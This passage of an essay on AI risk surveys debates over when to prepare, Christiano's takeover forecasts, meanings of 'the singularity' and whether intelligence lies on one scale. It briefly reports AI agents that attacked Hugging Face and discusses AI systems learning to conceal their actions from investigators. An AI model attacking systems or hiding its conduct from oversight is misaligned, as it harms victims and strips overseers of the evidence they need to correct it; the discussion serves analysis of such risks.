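Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the argument that it is too early to worry. In 2015 he said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that both might matter in "hundreds of years". *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison in March 2016 and added that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

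The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that when to start working on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought Ng's analogy was wrong, because people were spending heavily to make AI more capable but were not trying to move billions of humans to Mars. A better comparison, he argued, would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

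The disagreement is about when people have to start working on a remedy. If the danger arrives in year T and the remedy takes L years, they have to start by year T − L. The dates below are illustrative.

| Danger arrives | Latest start if the remedy takes 10 years | Latest start if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2215 | 2205 | 2185 |
| 2055 | 2045 | 2025 |
| 2030 | 2020 | 2000 |

If the danger was 200 years off, Ng could safely leave it to later generations, even if the remedy was slow. But if the remedy took 30 years, work on it had to begin within ten years to meet a danger 40 years off, and a danger 15 years off would arrive before the remedy was ready.

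In 2015 nobody knew the arrival date, and this strengthens Russell's case, because even a person who thinks the danger is probably remote has to plan for the chance that it is near. Suppose someone gave 2215 a 90% chance and 2030 a 10% chance. The average arrival date would be about 2196. If a remedy took ten years, waiting until 2186 to start on it would carry a 10% chance of starting 166 years too late.

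Ng also said he didn't know how to work productively on something so far away, and the asteroid example doesn't answer this. Astronomers know what an asteroid is and can calculate its path, but in 2015 nobody knew what a dangerous AI system would look like, and a lot of early work might have been useless. This was a good reason for many engineers to work on something else, but a weaker reason for nobody to prepare, since some precautions, such as deciding who can order a shutdown, depend little on how the machines work. The argument is also much weaker now that researchers have misbehaving agents to study.

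### Waiting for evidence

The economist Joshua Gans relied on the second half of the missing premise, that warning would come in time. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), he considered proposals to delay AI until people understood its harms. He argued that if regulators learn about harms mainly by watching AI in use, delay also postpones the learning. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it later. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommended small-scale experiments to find harms while people could still limit the damage.

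This is a much better argument than Bundy's or Floridi's, because it doesn't require machines to stay incompetent. It also meant Gans would have to change his mind if the evidence came. On 30 August 2026, after reading the independent investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, he wrote in *It's worse* that the moment had arrived "much faster than I imagined" and that there were no good options for dealing with it.

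His approach worked in one respect, in that the evidence arrived before any catastrophe. But a warning is useful only if people have enough time to act on it and use that time. Gans reported that OpenAI had paused training on its latest models, and that the industry had asked in an open letter for stronger cyber defences but not for slower development. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next month.

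Warnings also depend on machines being bad at hiding what they do. Investigators learned what the Hugging Face agents had done largely from the agents' own messages and written reasoning. A group that hid its actions well would leave much less evidence, and a year with no reported incidents could then mean either that machines were behaving or that they had learned not to get caught. Because present machines are bad at concealment, they are less dangerous and this is an unusually good time to study them, which is a reason to act on the problem early.

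### Forecasts old and new

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant AI systems would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

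Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nothing slows development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he puts the risk of an actual takeover in that year at about 10%. If a takeover would require such a system, these figures imply that building one would carry roughly a 30% chance of takeover within the year. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that his estimate rises to nearly 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps.

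Two founders of DeepMind have forecast when AGI might arrive, though not whether machines will take over. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years.

Prominent researchers have been badly wrong about this before, in both directions:

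| Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion within ten years (Herbert Simon and Allen Newell) | 1958 | Deep Blue beat the champion 39 years later |
| Machines will be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years (Simon) | 1965 | Still untrue after 61 years |
| A machine will pass the Turing test by 2018 (Eric Schmidt, then recently Google's chairman) | By 2016 | Jones and Bergen reported the first pass of a standard three-party test in 2025 |
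| Most people will rapidly notice that they are talking to a machine (Landgrebe and Smith) | 2019 | Wrong for short written chats by 2025 |

Simon's failures justify doubting anyone who is sure of a date, but not giving up on preparation. Simon and Newell's chess forecast came true, but took about four times as long as they predicted. If Hassabis is wrong by the same factor, AGI is about eight to twelve years away, and we would still have to start work almost at once on a remedy that takes ten years. Someone who thinks Christiano overstates next year's risk tenfold still accepts a 1% chance of losing control of the future within a year.

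Today's forecasters also have much more evidence than Simon did. They can watch agents complete long projects and speed up AI research, while Simon had a handful of programs that solved small, well-defined problems. That doesn't make Christiano's exact percentages reliable, since they are one expert's judgment and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.

### Does one fear crowd out the other?

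Bundy also wanted to put off worrying about smart machines because it distracted people from dumb ones. This argument has stayed popular. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. All three included Americans, and the second also included 1,500 people in the UK. They registered their hypotheses in advance. They randomly assigned participants to see five news items about AI as a catastrophic risk, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none, as a control. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely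 the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The catastrophe stories made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In the first experiment, people who read the stories rated AI as more capable of causing those harms too.

One result, from the second experiment, favored Bundy's view. The catastrophe stories lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after adjusting for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

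These results count against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which scary headlines make ordinary people care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence against Bundy's version. Participants could rate every risk as serious without giving anything up, but a government with one team of inspectors has to choose where to send them. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after showing people a few headlines, and did not track research funding, laws or years of news coverage. They also didn't ask about Bundy's worry that people trust machines with tasks beyond the machines' competence.

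The claim also assumes that the two dangers come from different machines, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled hackers with poor judgment. A team working on Bundy's problem and a team working on Christiano's would both have had to study them.

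## What people mean by the singularity

Bundy's second claim was that the concept of a singularity is ill conceived. That could mean at least four things:

- The concept contradicts itself, like a married bachelor, so nothing could ever fit it.
- It is too vague to be true or false, like a horoscope that promises "a change at work".
- It makes sense, but what it says is false.
- It makes sense and might even be true, but nobody has given good enough reasons to believe it.

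Critics have made all of these complaints. Yudkowsky (2007), who expects an intelligence explosion, objected that people combine ideas whose strongest versions contradict one another. The economist Robin Hanson spent more than a week trying to define the concept on the Extropians email list (1998), a forum for people interested in radical technological futures. He concluded that it seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Dubhashi and Lappin thought a singularity was extremely unlikely. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, says that the idea isn't impossible but depends on claims about growth that nobody has properly supported.

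Bundy objects that the concept of a singularity depends on a false picture of intelligence as a single scale. Without that scale, "machines exceed human intelligence" is undefined rather than false, just as it is undefined which of two countries is "ahead" until someone says at what. But several ideas of the singularity don't need the scale, so the objection works only against the others.

### How the word changed its meaning

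The word "singularity" entered this subject through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a mathematician, about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam didn't mention machines overtaking people. In the sentence before this recollection, he describes von Neumann's worry that civilization might stop valuing abstract science.

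Ulam also leaves it unclear which of the two men chose the word. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function varies so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. The word may have been only a figure of speech, but this technical meaning fits a future that is impossible to predict better than one in which some quantity grows to infinity.

Bundy credits von Neumann, by way of Ulam, with using "singularity" for the point at which artificial intelligence exceeds human intelligence. This is a mistake, possibly taken from Wikipedia, which a footnote in Bundy's manuscript cites for the term. Von Neumann's remark was about technology in general, so a false picture of intelligence can't undermine it.

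The idea that technology is accelerating towards a limit is older than the word "singularity". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and generalized this into a law of acceleration. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

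Good (1965) proposed the mechanism of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He thought it more likely than not that, before the end of the twentieth century, somebody would build a machine able to start one.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In a 1983 essay he wrote that once humans created intelligences greater than their own, history would reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defined it as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking only of normal progress. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the arrival of superhuman intelligence. This could come from computers,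 networks that "wake up", people closely linked to computers, or people with biologically improved brains. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the word famous and changed its meaning again. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his definition of the singularity as a period, rather than a point, when technology changes so fast and so deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life. According to Fisher and Severini, he expected this in the mid-2040s and thought of it as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence. He argued that any single technology grows fast and then levels off, but its successor grows even faster, so technology as a whole keeps advancing exponentially.

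### A form with three parts

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature. One places the singularity at the moment when progress is fastest and starts to slow down, which is almost the reverse of the usual idea. By this definition, the singularity may already have happened. One attempt to chart the history of physics put the midpoint at 1925.

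Yudkowsky sorts believers in the singularity into three schools, called accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder version of it. The term also has two other common senses. Bundy uses it for the date when machines overtake humans, and mathematicians use it for growth that passes every finite level before some fixed date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

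A loose definition can cover all five senses. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) describe an event or phase that will radically change human civilization, and they include genetic engineering and nanotechnology among its possible causes. Thorstad draws a stricter definition from their work, in which a singularity hypothesis is the claim that growth in a specified quantity will accelerate and that this growth will lead to a break in human history. Applying this stricter definition to each of the five senses shows how different they are.

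| Sense | Quantity | Accelerating growth | Break in history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology or the economy | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capability | Yes, because AI improves AI | Yes, if it goes far enough |
| Prediction horizon | None needed | Not needed | Yes, because forecasts stop working |
| Date machines pass humans | Intelligence | Not needed | Not necessarily |
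| Finite-time singularity | Any | Yes, without limit | Only in the equation |

The intelligence explosion is the only sense of the singularity that needs all three parts, and it is the one Thorstad attacks. In his version, the general intelligence of self-improving machines has to keep growing at an exponential or faster rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control human destiny. He assumes for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sound concept, but Bundy denies that it is, so answering one critic's objection wouldn't answer the other's.

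### What would have to be observed

To support a claim of **accelerating change**, somebody would have to pick a quantity and show that its growth rate is rising. A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant growth rate, so its curve has no special date. If it doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in any twenty years, whether the period starts in 1975 or 2025. The curve seems to turn sharply upwards on a graph, but the turn moves if one changes the scale of the axis. To get a date from such a curve, a forecaster has to add a threshold. In Bundy's account of Kurzweil, the threshold is the point at which the speed and memory of machines rival those of humans.

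Economic growth has accelerated greatly in the past. Sandberg describes a study in which Hanson fitted a model to estimates of world production over two million years. Production doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years when they farmed, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. But within each era the growth rate was roughly constant. If a singularity is a jump of this kind, there have already been two, and most people living through them could not have known.

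Lists of historical milestones are much weaker evidence, because the same list has been used to support conflicting conclusions. Theodore Modis collected major turning points in evolution and history and found that complexity best fitted an S-shaped curve, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the pace of major change was doubling every decade.

Sandberg points out that long historical trends probably can't confirm or refute **an intelligence explosion**, because it would be a new process. The evidence would have to come from AI research. AI would have to do a growing share of that research, and its contribution, not just extra chips, would have to make each generation of systems arrive sooner or improve more on the last. People inside AI companies could see this happening before it had dramatic effects on the rest of the world, so this is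 the easiest of the five senses of "singularity" to test in advance.

This sense of the singularity also doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. A machine that was better than people at designing AI could start the process even if it were bad at cooking or diplomacy. Bundy's main objection therefore doesn't apply to this sense, though his point that progress needs new algorithms still does.

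**A prediction horizon.** Evidence for Vinge's view would have to show that people's forecasts on many subjects are becoming unreliable at shorter and shorter range, and that superhuman intelligence is the cause. A few failed forecasts would not be enough, because forecasts fail all the time. Prediction can also have limits without superhuman minds. Sandberg describes an economic model in which supply and demand alone can make prices chaotic, so that a tiny error about today's price grows exponentially.

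Vinge suggested some symptoms of an approaching singularity. Science fiction writers were finding it harder to imagine the future, and radical ideas that had once taken decades to catch on now seemed to take about eighteen months. He admitted that this might just be his imagination failing with age.

The bold version, in which nobody can predict anything about a smarter mind, is almost certainly false. Yudkowsky illustrates it by saying that a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. But a beginner could have predicted that Deep Blue would beat another beginner. Hal Finney, another member of the Extropians email list, observed that even insects get some things right about humans. A butterfly that flees from large animals will flee from a person with a net without knowing what a butterfly collection is. People might likewise predict a few simple things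 about superhuman minds without understanding them.

In the same debate, Vinge reduced his view to two points: superhuman intelligence looked plausible within a few years if progress continued, and it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than any before. This modest version has the opposite problem, because nobody has a way to measure how understandable progress is. Hanson therefore had some reason to complain. Michael Lorrey argued that people would become smarter as they approached the horizon and see further, so it would always lie ahead of them. If so, nobody could ever observe the singularity. Vinge replied that the change would probably be as great as the one from chimpanzee to human, and that it might not make sense to say the same "we" had reached the other side.

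"The singularity" can mean the date machines pass humans, which depends on what they have to pass humans at. If one task is enough, machines did it at chess in 1997. If they have to pass humans at everything, they could be very powerful for decades before that date. Setting a date for overall ability requires some way of weighing GPT-6 Astra's success in mathematics against its failures on Epoch AI's work tasks, so this sense of the term depends most on whether intelligence can be placed on one scale.

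The meaning of the singularity also depends on who counts as a human. In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan suggested that companies were already superhuman intelligences, since no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747.

Machines could overtake people even if their progress never sped up, which Sandberg calls a linear takeover. Suppose that intelligence could be measured on a single scale, that machines start at zero and gain one point a year, and that nearly everyone scores between 95 and 105. Machines would score below nearly everyone for 95 years, but they would need only ten more years to overtake almost everybody.

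Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complicated chips, hardware would stop improving, and nothing would "wake up". In 1998 he ranked a failure to manage complexity as the second most likely future. His forecast of superhuman intelligence could therefore be proved wrong, even though his claims about what comes after are hard to test.

In a **finite-time singularity**, a quantity grows to infinity within a finite time. Nobody could observe it reaching infinity. At most, they could observe growth speeding up in a way that would lead there. For example, if the first doubling took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit into four years.

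Even a good fit would be weak evidence that the trend would continue. Thorstad recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Population stopped following the curve in the 1970s, and in 2026 the world has a little over eight billion people.

Hardly anyone who uses equations that reach infinity at a finite date expects that to happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field does, and treats the date as a sign that some limit missing from the model must take over before then. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential and still never reach a singularity. Kurzweil provisionally rejected equations that produce one because he thought infinite information unlikely. Critics are right that infinite growth is impossible, but Sandberg complains that they dismiss the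 technological singularity as unphysical because they assume it must involve an infinity.

### Where the senses conflict

Yudkowsky thinks the core claims of the three schools support one another. A person can consistently believe that advances in technology speed up further advances, that minds smarter than ours would make the future very strange, and that such minds could build even smarter ones.

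The strong claims can't all be true. Someone who predicts life in 2099 by extending today's trends in computing assumes that smarter-than-human machines won't make the future unpredictable or speed up progress enough to break those trends. The second assumption contradicts the strong version of the intelligence explosion.

Kurzweil is the clearest example of someone who forecasts confidently past the point where prediction supposedly fails. He places the singularity in the 2040s, then predicts that intelligence will spread out from Earth and fill the universe, rearranging matter to make it better at computing. Vinge was more careful, but he too spent much of his 1993 essay describing the world after the singularity, the point at which he said our models must be discarded. He later joked that he had no business speculating about it. His dates for the singularity don't conflict with his claim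 about our models, because they concern only the approach to it.

Brooks objects that believers use the unpredictability to give future AI whatever powers they like. He argues that if a technology is far enough beyond anything we understand, nobody knows its limits, so nobody can refute a claim about it. He is right to distrust this reasoning. If nobody can know what a superintelligence would do, nobody can know that it would kill everyone or cure every disease, so anyone who predicts either outcome has to give up the strong claim that nothing past the horizon can be predicted. They can still predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it, as one could expect Deep Blue to win without knowing its moves, but they need to give reasons for expecting that particular result.

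Brooks also compares belief in the singularity to a religion, with its own prophet and day of salvation. The comparison may fit some believers, but it doesn't show that their belief is contradictory, vague, false or unsupported.

Some combinations of claims, including some popular ones, are therefore contradictory, but none of the five senses of "singularity" is contradictory on its own.

### The event horizon

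In February 2025 Elon Musk said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." Four months later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that we were past the event horizon and that "the takeoff has started". The mathematician Klainerman quotes both in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and takes the event horizon to mean a point of no return.

In physics, the singularity is the place inside a black hole where the equations of general relativity break down and give infinite values. The event horizon is a boundary further out. Nothing that crosses it, not even light, can get back out, so people outside can't see in.

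Vinge's comparison was about being unable to see what lies ahead, whereas Musk and Altman seem to be talking about being unable to turn back. Either can be true without the other. A child on a water slide can see where it ends but can't turn back, while a driver who can't see through thick fog can still stop the car.

One useful idea from the black hole metaphor is that people might pass a point of no return with AI without noticing, just as an astronaut could fall through the horizon of a very large black hole without noticing anything unusual. This could happen, for example, if people gradually became more dependent on machines.

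But this also makes Altman's statement very hard to check. The astronaut can't detect the horizon with any measurement made on the spot, because its position depends on what light will be able to do in the future. The best test is to try to turn back. For AI, that would mean people seriously trying to halt its development and failing. The OpenAI training pause that Gans reported suggests that at least one company could still stop when it wanted to, though it doesn't show that all of them could stop together.

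Klainerman defines the point of no return as the point at which a system can keep improving itself without human help, and he doubts that AI has reached it. He says current systems can improve parts of the machinery they learn through, but only within a process that people direct. Even if he is wrong, a system that improved itself unaided would still need electricity and chips, and people might still be able to switch it off. Unaided self-improvement is therefore not the same threshold as a point of no return.

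Comparing AI progress to a black hole makes people's decisions sound like a law of nature. A black hole pulls things in whether or not anyone wants it to, but AI improves because companies, including the ones Musk and Altman were running, hire researchers and buy computing power.

Vinge argued that there could be no turning back. Every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage, he wrote, that a country that bans it only makes sure somebody else gets it first. This is a serious argument, but it depends on incentives, which might change under an agreement that rivals could check. Vinge himself thought people still had some influence over how the singularity began, as they do with an avalanche, although he admitted it might not be clear which way to push.

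## Whether intelligence can be placed on one scale

Bundy's main objection to the singularity is that the idea assumes every animal and machine can be ranked on a single scale, rather like IQ. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the fullest recent version of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments.
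2. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and a system can do well in some and badly in others.
3. Nothing determines how much each of them should count.
4. So there is no single correct ranking of systems, and "more intelligent than humans" has no definite meaning.
5. So nothing definite would rise in an intelligence explosion.

In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, a graph of intelligence over time has no meaningful vertical axis. Something may be growing, but "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially".

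Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), both seem to assume, mistakenly, that intelligence has one dimension and that agents are "well-ordered" in the mathematical sense, though neither discusses intelligence at length. Strictly, they need only a total order, in which one can compare any two agents.

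### Three systems and three abilities

Suppose there are only three abilities, each with a score out of 10, and three systems.

| System | Mathematics | Planning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Z | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Suppose X is better than Y at mathematics but worse at planning and persuasion. To say which is more intelligent, one has to decide how to combine their scores in these three areas.

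| Rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Half the weight on mathematics, a quarter on each of the others | 6 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Half the weight on persuasion, a quarter on each of the others | 4.25 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Multiply the scores and take the cube root | 4.2 | 4.7 | 7.8 |

Depending on the weights, X and Y can tie or either can win. Z wins with any positive weights because it has the highest score in every column. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

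GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, so it was the better system on those tests however the abilities are weighted. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed it on software engineering, so ranking those two requires deciding how much each skill counts.

The share of pairs of systems that one can rank depends on how their abilities are related. If three abilities were independent, one of two randomly chosen systems would beat the other on all three a quarter of the time. With ten independent abilities, that would be true of only about one pair in 500. If the abilities always rose and fell together, one could rank every system on a single scale. How misleading a single scale is therefore depends partly on how abilities are related in practice, which is an empirical question.

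### Better at nearly everything

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, requires only that a system far outperform humans in "virtually all domains of interest", so it doesn't need a single scale. Such a system would be in Z's position, with humans in the positions of X and Y.

The words "virtually all" are somewhat vague, since somebody has to list the domains and decide, for example, whether chess is one domain or several. But a vague term can still have clear cases. Some men are plainly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Similarly, a machine that was far better than every human at science, strategy, business and persuasion would clearly be superintelligent, even if it was bad at telling jokes.

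This reply is enough to keep the concept of superintelligence, but not to support the claim that intelligence will grow exponentially. The definition sets a threshold without providing a way to measure how far a system is from reaching it. X and Y both fall short of Z, and we can't tell from the definition which is closer.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that any machine will cross the line. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", with superhuman strengths alongside errors few people would make, as long as its architecture differs from the brain's. The forecast is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions, because a system can improve on all of them at once, as GPT-5 nearly did.

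Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view also gives no reason to expect that machines will stay harmless. They draw on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that AI may never pass through a roughly human-like stage. Anyone who waits for a machine with a normal human range of abilities before worrying about superhuman ones could therefore wait too long. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a bizarre mistake on one task doesn't show that a system lacks great ability elsewhere, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people are stupid.

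### A formal score for any agent

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to define a single score that could in principle be given to every possible agent. Their definition starts with an environment that repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

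The score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, and **Υ(π)** is its universal intelligence.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including ones with random events, in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(μ, π)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
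- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next number is 58. Legg and Hutter regard a preference for the simpler pattern as part of intelligence, so they give simpler environments more weight.

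A narrow system such as Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can't do anything in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, and picks the best one nine times in ten, would score higher.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test. But a definition can be useful even if we can only estimate the quantity it defines.

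The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. The reference machine is in effect the programming language that Legg and Hutter use to measure complexity, and the length of the shortest program depends on that language. They point out that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, enough for a program that translates between the two, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But K is an exponent in the weights, so even a few bits can change them a lot.

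Suppose one machine needs 100 bits to describe a board game and 110 to describe a negotiation, and another machine needs the same two lengths swapped. The board game then counts 1,024 times as much as the negotiation on the first machine, and the reverse is true on the second. If these were the only two environments, an agent that was good at the game and bad at negotiating would outrank an agent with the opposite strengths on the first machine and rank below it on the second. This is the same problem as with X and Y, except that the weights are now chosen implicitly, through the choice of a programming language.

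*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights given to those environments.

Legg and Hutter have shown that "more intelligent" can have an exact meaning for any two agents, however many dimensions intelligence has, but not that this is the meaning people care about when they worry about machines. They say that it's hard to know how well a human would score, since much of the brain is specialized for handling information from human senses, and that some learning algorithms might score almost as well. A machine could therefore outscore humans on this scale without anything important happening.

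### An explosion without intelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that an explosion doesn't need a single scale at all. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H, and makes three assumptions:

1. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of G can build systems with proportionately more of it.
2. People can build systems that have more of G than people do.
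3. G tracks H, some capacity that people care about, so that a large enough increase in G always brings an increase in H.

It follows that G will explode, and H with it, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents this. For example, G could be programming ability and H a particular kind of reasoning.

Let G(x) be the amount of G that a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest amount in any system that x could build. Suppose people have a G of 1 and build a machine with a G of 1.1. The machine has 1.1 times as much G as its builders, so by the first assumption its G′ is at least 1.1 times theirs, and it can build a successor with a G of at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. After n generations, G is at least 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 in the 49th generation.

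Chalmers's argument depends mostly on the proportionality in the first assumption, which could fail if each improvement made the next one harder. That objection is about growth, not about whether intelligence is one thing or many. The argument therefore answers Bundy's main objection.

But an explosion in G might not matter much. Chalmers lists capacities that people care about, such as the ability to do science, make weapons, take over the world, bring about peace and be happy. Few of these help a system to build better systems, so the rest will explode only if they correlate with a capacity that does. He thinks this is more plausible for science than for happiness, and calls how far such correlations hold in general "a substantive open question".

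The third assumption is easier to satisfy for two reasons. The correlation has to hold only within some type of system that people or machines can build, not across all possible minds. Also, a system with G doesn't need to have H itself, as long as G enables it to build another system that does. For example, a machine that is very good at designing AI but bad at negotiating might still design a good negotiator.

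Bundy could reply that G has many dimensions too. Designing AI takes programming, choosing experiments and judging results, and present models are much better at programming than at the other two. But researchers could measure the ability to design AI by what it achieves, such as how long a team of people or machines takes to halve the cost of training a model to a fixed standard. This would give a single number without a theory of intelligence, though it would cover only one kind of progress.

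### Do AI abilities rise together?

Chalmers's third assumption is partly a claim about correlation, and psychologists have studied such correlations in people for more than a century. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on number puzzles. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores. When psychologists apply it to human test results, they find a general factor, known as g. Many researchers think g is at the core of cognitive ability, but Chalmers notes that Shalizi (2007) regards it as a statistical artifact.

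Language models show a similar pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the analysis produced a general factor. Larger models scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or something more like achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training.

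Epoch AI found a general factor in newer models too, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). Overall capability was the largest source of differences between models. The second largest was a tendency to be good at working as agents but weaker at mathematics and vision, a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

Models with similar overall scores can still perform very differently on particular kinds of tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's index, but Fable 5.2 did much better on Epoch's work tests.

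A general factor doesn't prove that models have a single underlying ability. Developers train most language models in similar ways on much of the same text, and a company with more computing power can improve its model at nearly everything. Consider four imaginary models:

| Model | Computing power | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained mostly on mathematics | Low | 30 | 20 |
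| Small, trained mostly on writing | Low | 20 | 30 |
| Large, trained mostly on mathematics | High | 80 | 70 |
| Large, trained mostly on writing | High | 70 | 80 |

The correlation between mathematics and writing across all four models is about 0.92, but it comes from differences in computing power rather than a common ability. Among models with the same computing power, the one that is better at mathematics is always worse at writing.

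Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that every model shares, because it works from the differences between models. If every model in a sample scored zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, memory wouldn't correlate with anything, so the general factor wouldn't reflect it. A model with a high score on the general factor is better than other models, but it may still lack the range of abilities a person has.

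For the same reason, it's a mistake to interpret a language model's IQ score as we would a person's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that models already score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go along with many other abilities, but we can't assume the same of models.

The correlations are still useful for forecasting. If a company trains its next model much like its last one, but with more computing power, the new model will probably be better at most things. The correlations are a much weaker guide to an intelligence explosion, in which machines might change how they train their successors or concentrate on whatever helps AI research most. Programming could then improve rapidly while persuasion barely improved.

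### General and merely instrumental intelligence

The word "intelligence" may also change its meaning partway through an argument. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the standard argument for AI risk of doing this. They state it roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI may well arrive, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
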